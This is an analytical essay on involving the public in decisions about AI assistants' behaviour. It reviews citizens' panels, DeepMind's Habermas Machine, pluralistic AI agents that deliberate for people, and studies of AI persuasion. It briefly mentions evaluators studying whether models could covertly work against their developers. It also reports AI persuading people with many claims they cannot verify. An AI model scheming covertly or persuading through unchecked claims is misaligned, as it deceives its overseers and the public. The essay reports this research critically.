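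OpenAI has since let more outsiders examine its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get deep access to its internal systems. Apollo will study whether models, including some unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers' intentions. These evaluators can find problems that no citizens' panel would, and their public reports could help people challenge the company. But OpenAI selected them for their expertise, and they don't represent the public.

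### Attempts by public bodies

Governments and international organisations could make a consultation more independent of the companies, but their recent attempts have fallen short of controlling any AI system. In 2026 the European Commission received 23 recommendations from about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states. The Brussels Times reports that this European Citizens' Panel met for three sessions on democratic resilience, where AI was one of many topics, along with media literacy and inequality. The Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work, so they don't bind it.

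The panel's members could recommend policies, which is a broader role than ranking a company's answers. But a panel of 150 is too small to represent every minority. If organisers choose members at random, there is about a 22% chance that the panel will include nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but then they have to decide which groups matter for the subject.

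Governments discuss AI at the United Nations in a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and Global Citizens' Assembly, wants to add community assemblies and worldwide citizen deliberation to international talks. It published recommendations for the next Dialogue in July 2026 and was holding workshops in September to design a toolkit for local assemblies. The plan is still a proposal, and its assemblies would feed into discussions with no power to make a company change its product.

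A worldwide track would at least include people whom national consultations leave out. *Living constitutions* (2026) instead proposes that citizens continually help develop the constitution of a sovereign model, one that their own country controls. That makes the public easier to define, because the people consulted would largely be the people the model is meant to serve. But it wouldn't give them any influence over the foreign assistants that many of them would keep using.

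*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a representative council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three model constitutions. Companies that wanted federal contracts requiring this standard would have to train their models on one of the three. Frazier expects few companies to give up the contracts instead.

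In Arnstein's terms, this would be delegated power rather than consultation. But at least at first, the council would choose from drafts by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures, rather than write its own options. A well-organised church or right-to-die campaign could gather those signatures more easily than a few thousand disabled people who shared a particular fear. Frazier also expects large firms and other users to prefer models that meet the same standard. If he is right, a hundred Americans could shape what an assistant tells a dying woman in Madrid, who could not have joined the council.

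## When AI systems run the consultation or speak for the people consulted

Frazier's council would take three months of 100 people's time, and an AI company may want to hear from far more people and more often. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to do part of the work, by interviewing people, drafting statements they can agree on, or arguing on their behalf.

### Why organisers turn to AI

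James Fishkin, one of the researchers behind America in One Room, argues that a democratic process can usually achieve only two of three aims: including many people, treating them equally, and getting them to think carefully. A referendum achieves the first two, and a deliberative poll the last two. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could help with all three. They describe how public consultation improved the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patients' groups praised the new rules, but the process took 20 years.

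Reading the answers also takes a lot of time. Suppose ten million users each write 65 words about how an assistant should discuss assisted dying. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 43,000 hours to read them, or roughly 25 years of full-time work. The company could hire 100 readers for three months, but each would see only 1% of the answers, and someone would have to combine their summaries. A language model is much faster, and Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, report that the cost of running one at the same quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

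### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher whose theory inspired it. It works with small groups, usually of five, whose members never talk to each other directly. If the company used it for the assistant, a round would go like this:

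1. Each person privately writes a paragraph about how the assistant should respond to questions about dying.
2. A language model uses the paragraphs to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system treats these predictions as votes and picks the drafts that do best.
4. The group members rank those drafts themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
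5. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way. The members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Nearly identical drafts can split the vote. Suppose three of the five people favour neutral information, each in a slightly different wording, and the other two favour refusal. If only first choices counted, refusal would win with two votes, against one for each wording. The system avoids this by using full rankings and a voting rule that prevents such splits.

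To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and paid them a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals and wrote shorter statements, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

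Groups also became less divided. The researchers subtracted the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split four to one scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five changes the score by 40, so the average rise equals about one person in 25 joining the majority. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not become less divided. But in an exploratory analysis, the researchers found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so a good mediator, human or AI, may be enough.

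A system that looks for widely acceptable statements could easily ignore minorities. Tessler and colleagues measured how far each text leaned towards either side. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their views had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the critiques. But outside judges thought the machine's statements were no better than the human mediators' at including the minority's view.

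The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people who matched the British population on several characteristics. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions but didn't move at all on Brexit. Assisted dying is an equally familiar dispute, so it may be more like Brexit. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts. If all five people in a group wrongly believe that palliative care can't relieve breathlessness, their statement could repeat the mistake.

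### Whether agreement is the right target

Some critics object to the aim of the Habermas Machine more than to its performance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work things out by communicating. Volpe adds that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be structured to produce consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The machine's participants wrote alone, so they had little chance to form such relationships.

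Another critic, Palomo Hernández, points out that the system's design contains moral choices. Suppose five people would rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of ten, and another 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The first has a higher average, but the second is better for the least satisfied person. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues explain that an earlier version of the system could favor either the highest average or the least satisfied person. They see an advantage in an explicit rule that designers can inspect and change, for example to give minorities more weight. An explicit rule is better than just telling a chatbot to be fair, but whoever sets it still decides how much the fifth person's objection counts.

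### Agents that argue for people

The Habermas Machine still needs people to read, write and vote. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for people. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested a similar idea at Google DeepMind (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026). A pluralistic agent interviews a person about an issue and then represents that person in a discussion with other agents.

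In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each process also took in the views of four simulated people:

| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---:|
| Direct discussion | The person discussed the budget with four AI agents | 7.6 |
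| Pluralistic agents | An AI agent interviewed the person, then argued for them with four other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

People preferred taking part themselves, but Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the results of a questionnaire people answered after each process, in which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. On the ratings in the table, which people gave after trying all three processes, agents recovered only a little over half the gap. The fairness result is stronger because the remaining difference between agents and direct discussion could have been due to chance.

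The experiment didn't compare agents with a human assembly. In the direct discussion, each person faced four machines, and one participant found it hard to keep up with them. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt the agent had been "steamrolled", and another complained of having no control after the interview.

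People also changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent represented them (13.9 percentage points on average) than in direct discussion (15.4). That difference matters on Habermas's view because he wanted people to be open to each other's reasons. If the archbishop's agent receives a good reply to his argument, the archbishop still hasn't heard it. He also hasn't consented to anything his agent accepts, unless he gave it the authority to settle or approves the result afterwards.

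### How an agent gains influence

Anthis and colleagues ran another 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people, and randomly varied the agents' instructions. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the simulated person wanted. Suppose a person wants to split the money among four priorities at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group gives each 25 percent. The differences add up to 40 points, and the match score is 100 minus half that total, or 80.

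Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating the person's preferred figures also helped, though exaggerating them helped less than giving them honestly. Agents that spoke later had more influence too. Telling an agent to rely on logic rather than personal stories made no detectable difference.

Someone who knew this could tell their agent to write at length and refuse to compromise. If everyone did the same, nobody would have an advantage, but the agents would hardly be deliberating. Lynn Sanders worried that discussion favours practised speakers, and using agents could instead favour people practised at writing instructions. About 80% of the participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

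Organisers could limit the length of messages and vary who speaks last. Stubborn agents are harder to deal with, because some people have good reason to be stubborn. An agent that refuses every compromise on assisted dying, for example, may accurately represent an archbishop's views.

### Agreement on words and disagreement on trade-offs

Anthis and colleagues first held 1,000 discussions in which agents wrote general rules for governing swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied with the wording. The researchers then switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another.

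Language models may be more agreeable than people, so this doesn't show that humans would have agreed as quickly. But people also accept vague wording, as Sunstein observed about constitutions. For example, the archbishop and the campaigner could both sign a statement that the assistant should respect dying people's wishes and protect vulnerable people from pressure.

The company could test that agreement by asking both sides how many dying adults its safety filter may wrongly turn away to stop one dangerous answer. Suppose the campaigner says 20 and the archbishop says 2,000. If the company published only the statement, it could announce that the two sides agreed, even though their figures differ by a factor of 100.

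Some people will refuse to give a figure because they think certain wrongs shouldn't be traded against anything. The company should record that refusal as an answer. It should also ask people separately whether they agree with a statement and whether it describes the group fairly. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that someone may endorse a group statement because it seems the fair outcome of a discussion, without fully sharing its view.

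### Finding agreement or writing it

Enríquez and colleagues think AI should look for agreement among statements that people wrote themselves, as Polis did in Anthropic's consultation, rather than write a statement of agreement for them. They worry that AI that writes the agreement may replace deliberation instead of supporting it. They also cite evidence that language models' summaries tend to under-represent minorities and can change with the order of people's comments.

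Finding agreement isn't neutral either, since someone has to decide which statements to remove and how much support is enough. It can also miss a compromise that nobody has written down. A mediator could propose one, such as pairing neutral information with a mention of palliative care. The Habermas Machine's results show that a system that writes statements can give minorities more weight, at least when they can criticise a draft.

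A third option is to have people write the statement while AI helps them understand how others might react. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested this with 44 students, who drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A model predicted how much each of 90 previously interviewed people would support a draft. Some students saw only the predictions, while others could also hear clips of the interviewees explaining their experiences. Those with the clips reported understanding other perspectives better, and their drafts acknowledged more viewpoints.

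The predictions were about 82% accurate when the researchers compared them with the interviewees' survey answers. At that rate, the predictions for about 16 of the 90 people would be wrong. The students could also win a bonus for policies with the most support, so they had a reason to write whatever the model predicted people would like.

The objection to AI-written statements is strongest when the people they describe never see them. If the company lets participants reject a draft, compare it with their original comments and publish a dissent, the draft is only a proposal. With ten million participants, most won't do any of this, so the company would at least have to ask a random sample to review the draft.

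### Feeling heard by a machine

AI might also help people accept a decision they dislike, which is known as losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 181 Americans. About half first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and views. Separately, about half of all participants explored a display of other people's predicted positions and listened to those people describe their experiences. Everyone then saw three workplace policies decided against their wishes.

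Seeing and hearing the others raised trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations among people who hadn't given an interview, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. The researchers suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. The interview did make people feel more heard. Seeing and hearing the others had a smaller and less certain effect on willingness to abide by the decisions, and no clear effect on support for the policies.

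There were no real decisions, however. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers chose which profiles to display so that the average support matched the result they had planned. One participant correctly suspected that the percentages "were not real", but hearing their own recording convinced them that the profiles were genuine. A company could earn the same trust by selectively displaying real voices.

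### When AI persuasion is rational

An AI system that runs a discussion could also change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for them, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than they did. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans.

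AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it makes, which was about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up.

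Someone who hears 37 claims might change her mind for a good reason, because one of them is a true and relevant fact she hadn't known. Or she might just assume that a side with so much to say must be right. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell which happened, so a shift in opinion after talking to AI isn't enough to show that people found good reasons.

The company could learn more by having independent checkers tell participants afterwards which claims were false or misleading, then asking for their opinions again. If support fell, some of it had depended on those claims. The company could also give each side an equally capable AI advocate, and slow both down so that people had time to think of replies. Asking again months later would show whether the effect lasted. Five to ten months after the British conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of the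 human persuaders was no longer detectable.

AI can take part in a discussion without pushing people towards a conclusion. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave people in divisive online chats an assistant that suggested how to word their messages. Their chat partners rated the conversations more highly, and the suggestions didn't change anyone's policy positions. The Habermas Machine comes closer to persuasion, because it looks for statements people will endorse, though without arguing for a side. Its designers found no sign that slanted statements explained the shifts in opinion, but their study could have missed a small effect.

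Even if both sides had the same AI, the company supplying it would have power that neither side has. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Consulting people about a product through the product

An AI company that used its own model to consult people about its assistant would create a circular process. The model could write the questions, interview people, summarise their answers and draft the new rules, and the company could then train the next model on those rules. If the model tended to describe refusal as unhelpful, for instance, that tendency could affect every stage. OpenAI came close to this problem when it used an AI model to judge whether people's rankings matched its Model Spec.

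The choice of model can affect whose views prevail, even if nobody intends it to. When Anthis and colleagues randomly assigned models to agents, the agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence on the final budget, and the agents running on Mistral Large had the least. In these experiments, which were about AI safety policy, Google's Gemini wrote the budgets. There is no evidence that it favoured Google, but the results can't show whether another company's model would have written different budgets.

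Participants are unlikely to notice such a bias. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which people thought a chatbot was unbiased when it agreed with them and biased when it didn't, although the chatbots were equally biased. High satisfaction ratings are therefore weak evidence that a consultation was fair.

The people most opposed to the product may also stay away. In the pluralistic agents study, people who already liked AI were more satisfied with all three processes. The woman who thinks a machine should never discuss death with anyone would have to explain her objection to a machine. If she declined, the company would miss the kind of answer it needed to decide whether to offer the assistant at all.

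Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss companies' confidential matters. That might let public views influence decisions that companies now make in private. But a patient whose agent conceded after reading a confidential safety report couldn't check whether the agent had a good reason. If the company had also supplied the agent, she would have to trust the company about both the report and the agent.

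*Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten projects on public participation that OpenAI funded in 2023 and encourages other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. For the assistant, an independent organisation could run the consultation and compare summaries by models from several companies. That would remove the most direct conflict of interest, although leading models may share blind spots. The organisation could also publish people's original answers, with their permission, and have human readers compare a random sample with the summary. A sample of 400 answers would let them estimate the share that the summary misrepresents to within about five percentage points. This check would not detect slanted questions, so outsiders would also need to review the questions before the interviews began.
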